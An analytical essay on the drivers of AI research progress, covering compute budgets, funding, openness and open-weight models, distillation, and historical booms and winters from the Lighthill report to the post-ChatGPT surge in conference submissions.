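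Like OpenAI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent only a small part of their research compute budgets on final runs. Both companies had to disclose their research compute spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of it at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

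How AI labs divide their compute suggests how much they value discovery compared with scale. OpenAI could have made its final training runs about ten times as large if it had spent its whole 2024 research compute budget on them. On the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a tenfold increase in training compute adds only as much as the best models recently gained in about eight months from more compute and better methods together. OpenAI evidently expected more from its experiments, although it may also have lacked the time or data to use so much compute in a single run.

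### Private money and public money

Since the 30-fold rise in corporate AI investment up to 2021, single companies have begun to raise sums larger than the budgets of most national programmes. Cailian Press reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in early 2026 and that Anthropic raised $65 billion. Together, the two rounds equal about two thirds of the $285.9 billion in total private US AI investment reported in the *AI Index Report 2026*.

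Much of this money has not yet bought any research. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) calculates from the filing that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Anthropic has also agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, around three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Investment totals for 2026 are therefore a poor measure of research done that year, and better reflect what labs hope to do in the next few years.

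Public schemes in the United States are far smaller. When Howell wrote in 2014, the programme behind the energy grants spent about $2.2 billion a year across 11 federal agencies and every kind of technology. The national AI research resource that prompted CSET's survey would have cost $2.25 billion, a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. The main exception among governments is China, whose government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms, though over more than two decades.

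The research resource could still have made a large difference to universities. Denain and Wu assume that an advanced chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent. At those prices, $2.25 billion would rent 86,000 to 171,000 chips for a year, or 5 to 10 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. That is enough for 1,500 to 3,000 projects of 500,000 GPU-hours each, a size that very few researchers in CSET's survey had ever reached.

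### Whether the grant studies apply to AI

Goolsbee's problem applies less to money spent on compute, because factories can make more chips much faster than universities can train more researchers. Suppose a lab doubles its research budget. If it could spend the money only on people, and higher pay absorbed as much of it as GATE assumes, research effort would rise by 27 percent. If 47 percent of the budget goes on compute and the lab can buy twice as much compute at the same price, effort would rise by 57 percent. If compute's share is two thirds, Ho and Whitfill's figure, effort would rise by 72 percent.

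With a λ of 0.4, the first lab would progress 10 percent faster and the other two 20 and 24 percent faster. So an elasticity from a field where most funding goes to salaries could easily understate the effect of money on AI by half.

The weak part of this calculation is its assumption of a constant price, which may hold for one lab but not for all of them at once. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had exactly half and took over the rest, their compute would double. OpenAI's capacity has been quadrupling every year, and at that pace a doubling covers only six months of growth. After that, the labs would depend on new chips, and extra money would partly go to chipmakers and cloud companies, much as the government's money went to physicists in Goolsbee's study.

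Electricity is also a limit. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the power it needed rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Power grew more slowly because newer chips do more with each watt. But if the power OpenAI needs keeps tripling every year, it will reach about 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027, enough for more than 13 million average American homes. Money can pay for power stations and grid connections, but they often take more than a year or two to build.

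Rivalry between labs is a reason to expect less from the money. At the end of 2025, the five developers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, including OpenAI's 1.7 million. If all five ran the same experiments in secret, they would together discover little more than OpenAI could alone. The real overlap must be smaller, because staff change jobs and labs pursue different ideas. But the λ of 0.4 comes from Stockfish, an open project whose developers can see one another's tests, so it probably allows for too little repetition among companies that hide their results.

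The high return that Fieldhouse and Mertens found is also a poor guide to private AI spending, because it came from nondefence research, much of which was published. Frontier labs work in secret and aim at a product, which makes their research more like the defence research for which Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear benefit. The resemblance is partial, because a lab sells its product to anyone, including researchers who can use it in their own work.

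Denain and Wu looked for signs that labs behind the frontier avoid repeating experiments. A company that can learn from the leaders' papers and models should need fewer experiments of its own, so final training runs should take a larger share of its compute budget. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which fits this reasoning, although it falls to about 12 percent without MiniMax's video models. Z.ai's share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Either Z.ai was exploring its own ideas, or it was spending compute to learn things other labs already knew.

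## Openness in AI: shared datasets, code, papers and model weights

Z.ai might have skipped some of those experiments if its rivals had published theirs. Through most of the 2010s, the leading AI companies published their methods and often their code. American frontier labs now keep most of their methods secret. Several Chinese companies release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of their best models, so anyone can run and change the models.

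### Bostrom's argument

In 2017, when the large labs were still fairly open, Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether openness speeds up AI development. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing code and publishing ideas as soon as practical.

He argued that in the short term, openness spreads existing methods, because more people can use the best ones at little cost. He expected this to help only slightly, because Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work at conferences and gave away some of their software.

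Over a period long enough for new research, he thought openness could speed up or slow down research. Researchers at different organisations would repeat less of each other's work, and nobody would have to negotiate over patents. But a company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it, so a law or professional norm that forced developers to be open might lead them to invest less.

Bostrom thought companies would still have some reasons to invest. By doing their own research, they learn to use other people's discoveries. They have a head start even when they publish an idea, because rivals need time to copy it. They can also sell something the idea makes more valuable, as software companies do when they give away a program and charge for support. And openness helps them hire, since researchers like to publish work that shows other employers how good they are.

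He concluded that a general rule could speed up or slow down progress. A single lab that chose to be more open than its profits justified would probably speed up progress, at least if it shared theory or general methods instead of a finished product, but he expected the effect to be modest.

The argument about a single lab assumes that the lost profit would otherwise have been spent on consumption that has no effect on technology, but a frontier lab would more likely have spent it on chips and researchers. Bostrom also cites an economic model in which freely shared research can displace more commercial research than it adds.

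Bostrom's point about hiring has held up poorly since 2017. OpenAI more than doubled its staff every year between 2022 and 2025 despite its secrecy. Researchers may still prefer to publish, as Bostrom argued, but high pay at well-funded labs may have made up for losing the chance. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living.

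The evidence on whether openness discourages investment is mixed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have kept training new models while giving their weights away, so openness has not removed their reasons to invest. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but in April 2026 the company released its Muse Spark model only as a paid or hosted service. It plans to "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases.

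Bostrom's reason for expecting openness to have a small short-term effect no longer applies to the frontier, because the labs now keep so much of what they know secret. Publishing that knowledge would give outsiders far more than it would have in 2017. He also predicted that if everyone had the same algorithms, most of the remaining differences between developers would come from compute and data. Epoch AI similarly concludes that copying methods probably can't make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

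### Shared data, shared code and contests

The statistician David Donoho, in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), attributes AI's rapid progress to three practices that matured together: researchers share their data, share code that others can run immediately, and compete on the same task with a public ranking. A researcher can then rerun another team's experiment within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves.

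Donoho argues that a field needs contests, shared data and shared code. Without a contest, researchers have no agreed goal, and without shared data, as in much clinical research, they can't compare results. Without shared code, they can see who won but can't build directly on the winner's work. His example is the $1 million contest that Netflix ran to improve its film recommendations, where competitors did not widely share their code.

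Scientists in other fields have more trouble reusing each other's work. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large study in which 38 percent of shared code was unusable and only 31 percent of analyses could be reproduced. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods in 255 machine learning papers without looking at the original code, and succeeded with 63.5 percent. His success rate rose to 85 percent when the original authors helped. The two studies used different tests, so they only weakly support Donoho's ranking of the fields.

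ImageNet, a free collection of labelled photographs, is probably the best-documented case of all three practices. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's creators gathered more than 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories and paid people online to check the labels, because the job was too large for a small team.

In 2010 the organisers started a yearly contest with 1,000 of the categories and about 1.5 million images, over 70 times as many images as the leading earlier contest. Each team trained a program on the labelled images and ran it on new ones, whose labels the organisers withheld. The program could make five guesses for each image, and the error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The later results in the table come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which gives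 a trained person's error rate as about 5 percent.

| Year | Winner | Error rate | Teams in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | 11 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 4 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 24 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 36 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | – |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | – |

AlexNet, a deep neural network that three researchers at the University of Toronto trained on graphics chips, was the only entry of its kind in the 2012 contest. The deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton later wrote that most specialists had "largely forsaken" this type of network until then (quoted in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, 2019).

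Other researchers adopted the method quickly. Of the 24 teams in 2013, 18 entered the part of the contest that AlexNet had won, and nine of them beat its score. One of the nine was Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone. So many groups would probably not have caught up within a year if the Toronto team had kept its method secret, or if each group had tested its programs on different photographs.

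The same record also shows the limits of sharing. The contest helped a good idea spread, but someone had to have the idea and the chips to try it. Teams had the data and the contest in 2010 and 2011 too, yet the winning error rate fell by only 2.4 points. In 2012 the runner-up's error rate was 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous winner's, though some categories had changed. Donoho may be right that another method could have produced AlexNet's gain and attracted the same investment afterwards, but none of the five other teams in 2012 came close.

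Donoho doesn't estimate how much slower AI progress would have been without these practices. He also says the world's computing capacity had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, which is an obvious rival explanation. Shared contests probably sped up computer vision in the 2010s, but we can't tell how much of the progress came from openness and how much from cheaper computing.

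### Papers, code and software libraries

AI researchers usually post their papers on preprint servers, where anyone can read them before a journal or conference has reviewed them. Review often takes several months, so preprints let others start follow-up work that much earlier.

Free software libraries such as Meta's PyTorch save time by handling the routine work of training a neural network, so a researcher who wants to test one new component doesn't have to write the rest of the code. Their effect on research speed is hard to measure because nearly everyone in the field uses them, leaving no comparable group without them.

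Studies of shared code usually count citations. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) found that the share of papers with code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major conferences in machine learning, robotics and control, and that the top 1 percent of NeurIPS papers by citations consistently came with code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it.

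Hicsonmez and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. Strong teams may be more likely to release code, and authors may take more trouble over code for their best papers. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, cites an earlier study that tried to correct for such differences by comparing similar papers. That study found about 20 percent more citations after authors put their code on the hosting site GitHub. At the Brazilian conference, the advantage disappeared once a few exceptionally popular papers on Portuguese were left out.

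Shared data may matter more than shared code in fields where data is scarce. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) examined 500 medical imaging papers and found that those using public datasets received 60.8 percent more citations a year than those using only private data. The plausible range is wide, from 28 to 110 percent, and the study could not adjust for the authors' reputations.

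The 20 percent estimate seems the most believable of these, partly because it is close to what the best natural experiments in other sciences found. It doesn't mean that sharing code makes AI research 20 percent faster, since some of the extra citations might otherwise have gone to equally good papers without code.

Reuse is also uneven. Researchers who release code often acknowledge the earlier projects they built on, and a fifth of those projects receive 81.5 percent of the acknowledgements. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that many of the most acknowledged projects are large models with public weights, often released without their training code or data. A few important releases may therefore matter more to the field than the percentage of papers that come with code.

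### How far open models lag

Open weights let researchers start from a model that cost millions of dollars to train. They can retrain it for a new purpose, study how it works or use its answers to train another model. How useful open weights are for frontier research depends partly on how far the best open model is behind the best closed one.

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. This method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better, after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model's score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch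 AI's trend data, and at that rate an 8-point gap suggests a lag of about seven months.

*How far behind are open models* (2026) measured how long open models took to match each score that a closed model had already reached on 17 benchmarks. The lag was roughly twice as long on benchmarks with private questions. Developers of open models may train more heavily on public tests, which would make those models look better than they are. But evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and hosting faults may lower the scores.

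Government evaluators have made their own estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models carry out cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for cyber skills, from October 2026.

| Test | Open model | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index | best available | 4 to 6 months |
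| Public benchmarks | best available | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | best available | 8 to 10 months |
| US government tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| UK government cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag seems to be about six to eight months, though it varies widely between tasks. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of web-page coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot planned to release the model's weights ten days later.

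A short lag between closed and open models could mean that open developers learn quickly from closed ones, have good ideas of their own, or both. It doesn't measure how much openness adds to progress at the frontier. Openness adds to that progress only if closed labs learn something from open models that they would not have found as soon by themselves.

Labs can also share models that are useful to researchers while keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. The open model scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below o1, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, while GPT-5 scored 150.

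### What DeepSeek gave away

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and disclosed little about its training. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores, so secrecy had protected OpenAI's lead for a little over four months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

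DeepSeek also published a paper on its training method. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and training strengthened the reasoning that led to correct answers. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that played a number game. This showed that the method worked on a small scale, but it fell far short of rebuilding R1. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to rebuild the training data and code, which DeepSeek had not released.

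It was much easier to train other models on R1's answers, a technique known as distillation. DeepSeek did this with Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. After training on R1's answers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

A lab that keeps its methods and weights secret can still help its rivals by selling access to its model, because they can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

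R1 also changed what some other companies released. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as one reason. But R1 had limited practical value at first. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic makes its money from.

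*How far behind are open models* reports that the lag between open and closed models was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 and has grown since. This may be because closed labs could also read DeepSeek's paper and had far more compute to apply it. Openness can help leading labs at least as much as the labs behind them when an idea becomes more valuable with scale.

### When the frontier labs stopped publishing

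OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind restricted publication more gradually. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had begun to hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important.

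Outside estimates of training compute also reflect this change. For 2025, Epoch AI's data include figures for open models such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b, but none for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The wider field may also be becoming less open. The share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues studied, and it had been falling since 2023 at two of them. They mention that one common reason for not sharing code is that companies want to hold back competitors, but they did not test whether this caused the decline.

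AI progress did not slow down after 2023, which suggests that openness is not essential to rapid progress. GPT-4 scored 126 on the capabilities index at its launch, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a gain of about 11 points a year. Progress was faster in the second half of that period, after reasoning models appeared. These models were probably the most important new method of these years, and they came from a lab that had already stopped publishing details of its best work.

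This is good evidence against the strongest claims for openness, including any reading of Donoho that makes progress depend on every leading team sharing its code. It is much weaker evidence that secrecy did no harm, because more spending could easily have made up for the damage. Based on Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. If secrecy had made that effort 30 percent less effective, less than four months of growth would have made up the loss, which is too small a setback to detect in a yearly trend.

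Secrecy was also incomplete, because researchers kept changing employers and could infer what was possible from a rival's product. A small academic team had already come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, despite having little public information. If secrets last only a few months, labs lose some time to repeated work but still end up with most of the same ideas.

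Frontier labs also continued to benefit from earlier shared work, such as the Transformer, which Google published in 2017, even after the publishing stopped. The full harm from secrecy may not have appeared yet. When the US government kept wartime inventions secret, the loss of later patents was concentrated three or four years afterward. The same delay after GPT-4's release in 2023 would place the loss in 2026 or 2027, though it could come sooner because AI moves faster than wartime industry did.

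Universities and open developers are also still publishing, and closed labs can use their ideas. This works well for a few secretive labs, but it would work less well if the others stopped publishing. The experience since 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the whole field became secretive.

By Bostrom's argument, secrecy may also have helped to attract the money. It could then have increased funding while reducing the results from each dollar, and the trend in capabilities would show only the combined effect.

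Comparing open and closed labs can't separate these effects either, because the main open developers are Chinese companies with much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Labs that changed policy, such as Baidu and Meta, might allow a better comparison if someone tracked the research that others built on their models before and after the change. But Baidu opened its model in response to the success of DeepSeek, which was also giving other researchers new methods to build on.

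## Attention: booms, winters and state programmes in AI's history

DeepSeek's sudden success helped persuade Baidu to change its policy, and waves of attention have redirected AI research several times before. The order of events gives a rough test of what such a wave achieves, since people and money may have helped cause an advance if they arrived before it, but otherwise can contribute only to later ones. The test is rough because each episode happened only once and usually had several causes.

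### The British cuts of the 1970s

In the 1960s a large grant from Britain's Science Research Council helped the University of Edinburgh set up a department for machine intelligence. According to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), by the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI was not delivering the promised results. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the field. He submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it the next year.

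Lighthill argued that AI programs could solve toy problems but failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively with the size of the problem. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave AI its name, was unimpressed and noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. McCarthy later added that AI researchers had recognised this explosive growth from the beginning.

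Many people have blamed the report for the dramatic slowdown that followed, as *What is science for?* (2020) notes, but British AI would probably have had a difficult decade even with a more favourable review. The council already had doubts before it commissioned the review. Edinburgh's department was so divided that the university considered moving one of its research groups elsewhere. The department also lacked the computer it wanted, the American DEC-10 that most US researchers used, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill 1973 Report*.

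Wikipedia's *AI winter* says that AI research continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, though it also describes a "complete dismantling" of AI research in England. In 1977 David Warren and his colleagues at Edinburgh produced a fast version of Prolog, a logic-based programming language, for the DEC-10 computer. Within five years Japan had made logic programming the basis of a national project.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

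Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that would draw logical conclusions from stored facts, with many processors working at once. Over ten years the project received ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

Japan's announcement alarmed other governments and was one reason Britain and the US soon began programmes of their own. Britain began the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, a decade after Lighthill's report. In the same year the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent an extra $1 billion on computer research by 1993, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). Together the two programmes cost more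 than three times as much as Japan's project.

The Japanese engineers built much of what they had planned. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, completed a prototype that combined ten years of its research. In an outside evaluation, *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and for its enormous gains from running processors in parallel.

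But few companies wanted the machines. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that specialised ones soon lost their advantage, and the American market for computers built to run AI programs had collapsed in 1987 for much the same reason. In June 1992 the *New York Times* called the project "Japan's Lost Generation" in a headline.

In *Japan's technology policy* (1996), Nakamura and Shibuya defend the Fifth Generation project by arguing that its goal was basic research for the whole world, not industrial competitiveness. The same *New York Times* article, which Thayer Watkins of San José State University quotes, also credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. That is many more than the 100 Ishikawa counts, perhaps because it includes engineers at participating companies. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought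 the most valuable part was the plan itself, because it brought leading experts together and spread their conclusions through Japanese industry.

DARPA organised its programme around three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme advanced parallel computing but fell far short of machine intelligence. A new head of DARPA's computing office cut its AI work sharply after 1987. Some of the research still proved useful. In 1991 the American military used an AI planning program called DART to organise transport for the Gulf War, and DARPA later said the savings had repaid 30 years of its spending on AI.

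The boom of the 1980s also followed a success. Since 1980, the computer maker DEC had been configuring customers' orders with an AI program that applied thousands of hand-written rules and saved the company millions of dollars a year. Governments then spent nearly $2 billion, much of it on similar methods, but today's leading systems descend from neural networks, which learn from examples. DARPA funded some work on neural networks, but it was a minor part of the agency's programme. One example was a small network that Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained in 1989 to steer a research van.

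Attention in the 1980s brought a lot of money very quickly, but officials had to choose what to spend it on when nobody knew which approach would work.

### What the winters cost

Historians usually date the AI winters to the mid-1970s and to the years after 1987. Many of the ideas behind modern AI come from those periods or the short gap between them, including four that did not take large budgets. Kunihiko Fukushima published an early network for recognising images in 1980. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had built a network that read handwritten postcodes by 1989, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997.

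Computers also kept getting cheaper, because banks, offices and game players were buying them whatever happened to AI. This probably mattered more than the winters. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) implies that AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, took about 5 × 10^17 calculations to train. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of 1988, could do at most 2.7 billion a second, so training AlexNet on it would have taken about six years. In 2012, two graphics cards made for video games trained it in less than a week. More researchers in 1988 could not have closed that gap, although they might have found methods that needed less compute.

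The opposing case is that AI winters drove talented people away and delayed good ideas. Hinton took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the years after Lighthill's report, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to the United States, then to Canada. Britain lost him, but he kept working on AI. The people who gave up AI altogether are a more serious loss, and nobody knows what they would have discovered.

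Delays to ideas are easier to document. Paul Werbos described how to train neural networks with backpropagation in his 1974 thesis, 12 years before the paper that made it popular. In 1969, Fukushima used the simple mathematical function that later helped AlexNet train quickly, but most researchers took it up only around 2010. If more people had been working on neural networks, someone would probably have noticed both ideas sooner. It is less clear how much difference this would have made, because the computers of the time could train only small networks.

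A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a six-year winter halves the number of researchers. With a λ of 0.4, as in GATE, methods would improve about three quarters as fast, and the field would lose about a year and a half of progress, though it would later recover some of that. (Douglas and Verstyuk's data are too sparse to test this.)

The loss could have been greater if the missing researchers would have explored neural networks while everyone else was writing rules. But graphics chips became practical to program for general purposes only around 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. A larger field is unlikely to have produced AlexNet more than a few years before 2012 unless it had also created such a dataset earlier. The winters probably delayed AI by a few years at most, and possibly by much less.

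### The rush after 2012

The influx of people came after the ImageNet result. NeurIPS had 1,354 attendees in 2010 and 1,676 in 2012. Attendance rose 19 percent in 2013, 29 percent in 2014 and 49 percent in 2015, and reached 8,008 in 2017. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which deep learning researchers founded in 2013, received 67 papers that year and 490 in 2017.

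Companies invested quickly after AlexNet. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and a young London company called DeepMind bid for the three-person firm that AlexNet's creators had just set up. Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021). It then bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for £400 million.

The people Google acquired in both purchases went on to make important advances. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, helped develop a new method of machine translation at Google in 2014. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and an early version had played on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, far more than most universities could have provided. This is the best historical evidence that attention can speed up AI, because a striking result brought in money within months, and the money gave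 successful researchers equipment they could not otherwise have afforded.

Before the ImageNet result, Google had started its own deep learning group in 2011, and several companies had found that neural networks improved speech recognition. These companies would probably have expanded this work without the ImageNet result, though perhaps more slowly.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Officials must have been preparing the plan before that match, so the earlier victory over Lee Sedol is more likely to have influenced it.

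### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, that August, so the rush of attention and money after ChatGPT's release can't have helped create either one. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before GPT-3 but after OpenAI had shown with GPT-2 that larger language models could write surprisingly well.

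The table shows how the conferences grew. The ICLR figures come from Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*, and most of the NeurIPS submission counts come from its *nips statistics*. The NeurIPS counts for 2020 and 2025 come from the organisers' *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process* (2025). Sokolov and Kogan's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026) gives the attendance for 2026 but not the number of submissions.

| Conference year | ICLR submissions | NeurIPS submissions | NeurIPS attendance |
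|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,594 | 9,467 | 22,823 (online) |
| 2021 | 3,014 | 9,122 | 17,091 (online) |
| 2022 | 3,422 | 10,411 | 15,390 |
| 2023 | 4,955 | 12,345 | 16,382 |
| 2024 | 7,304 | 15,671 | 19,756 |
| 2025 | 11,672 | 21,575 | about 26,400 |
| 2026 | 19,814 | – | about 35,000 |
| 2027 | about 60,000 | – | – |

NeurIPS accepted 7,896 papers in 2026. If its acceptance rate was the same as in 2025, it received about 32,000 submissions. ICML, another leading conference, received more than 24,000 that year. The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) gave a figure of 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027 in a social media post. That would exceed the total for all earlier years of the conference, about 56,000.

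Researchers submit papers to ICLR in the autumn before the meeting, so the 45 percent rise in submissions for the 2023 meeting came just before ChatGPT's release. The rush had evidently begun already, perhaps because image generators had been in the news in the summer of 2022. Growth at NeurIPS fits better with the usual view that ChatGPT started the rush. Submissions there rose 19 percent in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT, then 27 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2025.

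The latest figures are a weaker measure of how many people work in the field, because AI can now write papers. Attendance at NeurIPS rose by about a third in both 2025 and 2026, while submissions to ICLR roughly tripled in one year. ICLR's organisers warn that AI systems can produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who can't verify the claims in them. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) found 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with placeholders where results should be. Some contained reminders to replace invented numbers with real measurements before submission. Shah cautions that this does not prove that AI wrote them or that anyone meant to deceive.

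The rush into AI after ChatGPT probably did more to pay for the large-scale development of reasoning models than to produce the idea. OpenAI had been training models to check solutions to mathematics problems since 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The acceleration that Epoch AI found began with reasoning models in late 2024, less than two years after that release. Most students who chose AI because of ChatGPT were still at university then, but investors' money and experienced engineers who moved from other work could have arrived soon enough to help.

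### Whether crowds slow a field

New ideas can also be harder to notice in a larger field. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000.

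Chu and Evans think that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on the ones everybody knows. A new paper then has little chance of becoming widely known gradually, and must attract a lot of attention at once. If they are right, doubling the number of researchers could raise the number of good ideas without doubling the number that anybody uses. In the idea production function, this would lower λ.

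Their evidence concerns citations, though, and a field may keep citing the same papers because they are still the most useful. AI also seems to change topics quickly despite its size. Sokolov and Kogan compared the abstracts of papers at the main conferences of 2026. Between April and December, the shares that mentioned coding agents or agents' memory more than doubled, while the share on chain-of-thought reasoning fell by about 40 percent. But these are different conferences with somewhat different interests, and many of the new topics still involve using the same kind of model.

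Klinger and colleagues (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, were worried about AI research concentrating on one kind of model. The variety of topics in the field grew at first as people tried deep learning on new problems, then levelled off and may have begun to fall. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than other organisations, doing more work on language, vision and the hardware for large systems, and less on health and ethics. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller universities may help preserve variety, and that collaborations with companies could reduce it.

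This concentration arguably helped AI progress. The systems that have written software and proved famous conjectures since Klinger and colleagues published in 2020 came mostly from the approach they feared was crowding out the rest. When thousands of people improve the same kind of model, they can share tools, chips and tests, and each improvement helps all of them. The field would probably have advanced more slowly over these years if it had divided its effort evenly among ten approaches.

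But deep learning was available in 2012 only because a few people had kept working on it when most specialists thought it was a mistake. The harm from narrowing research to one approach will appear only if that approach stops improving and few people have developed an alternative. We can't tell from the record since 2020 how large that harm might be.

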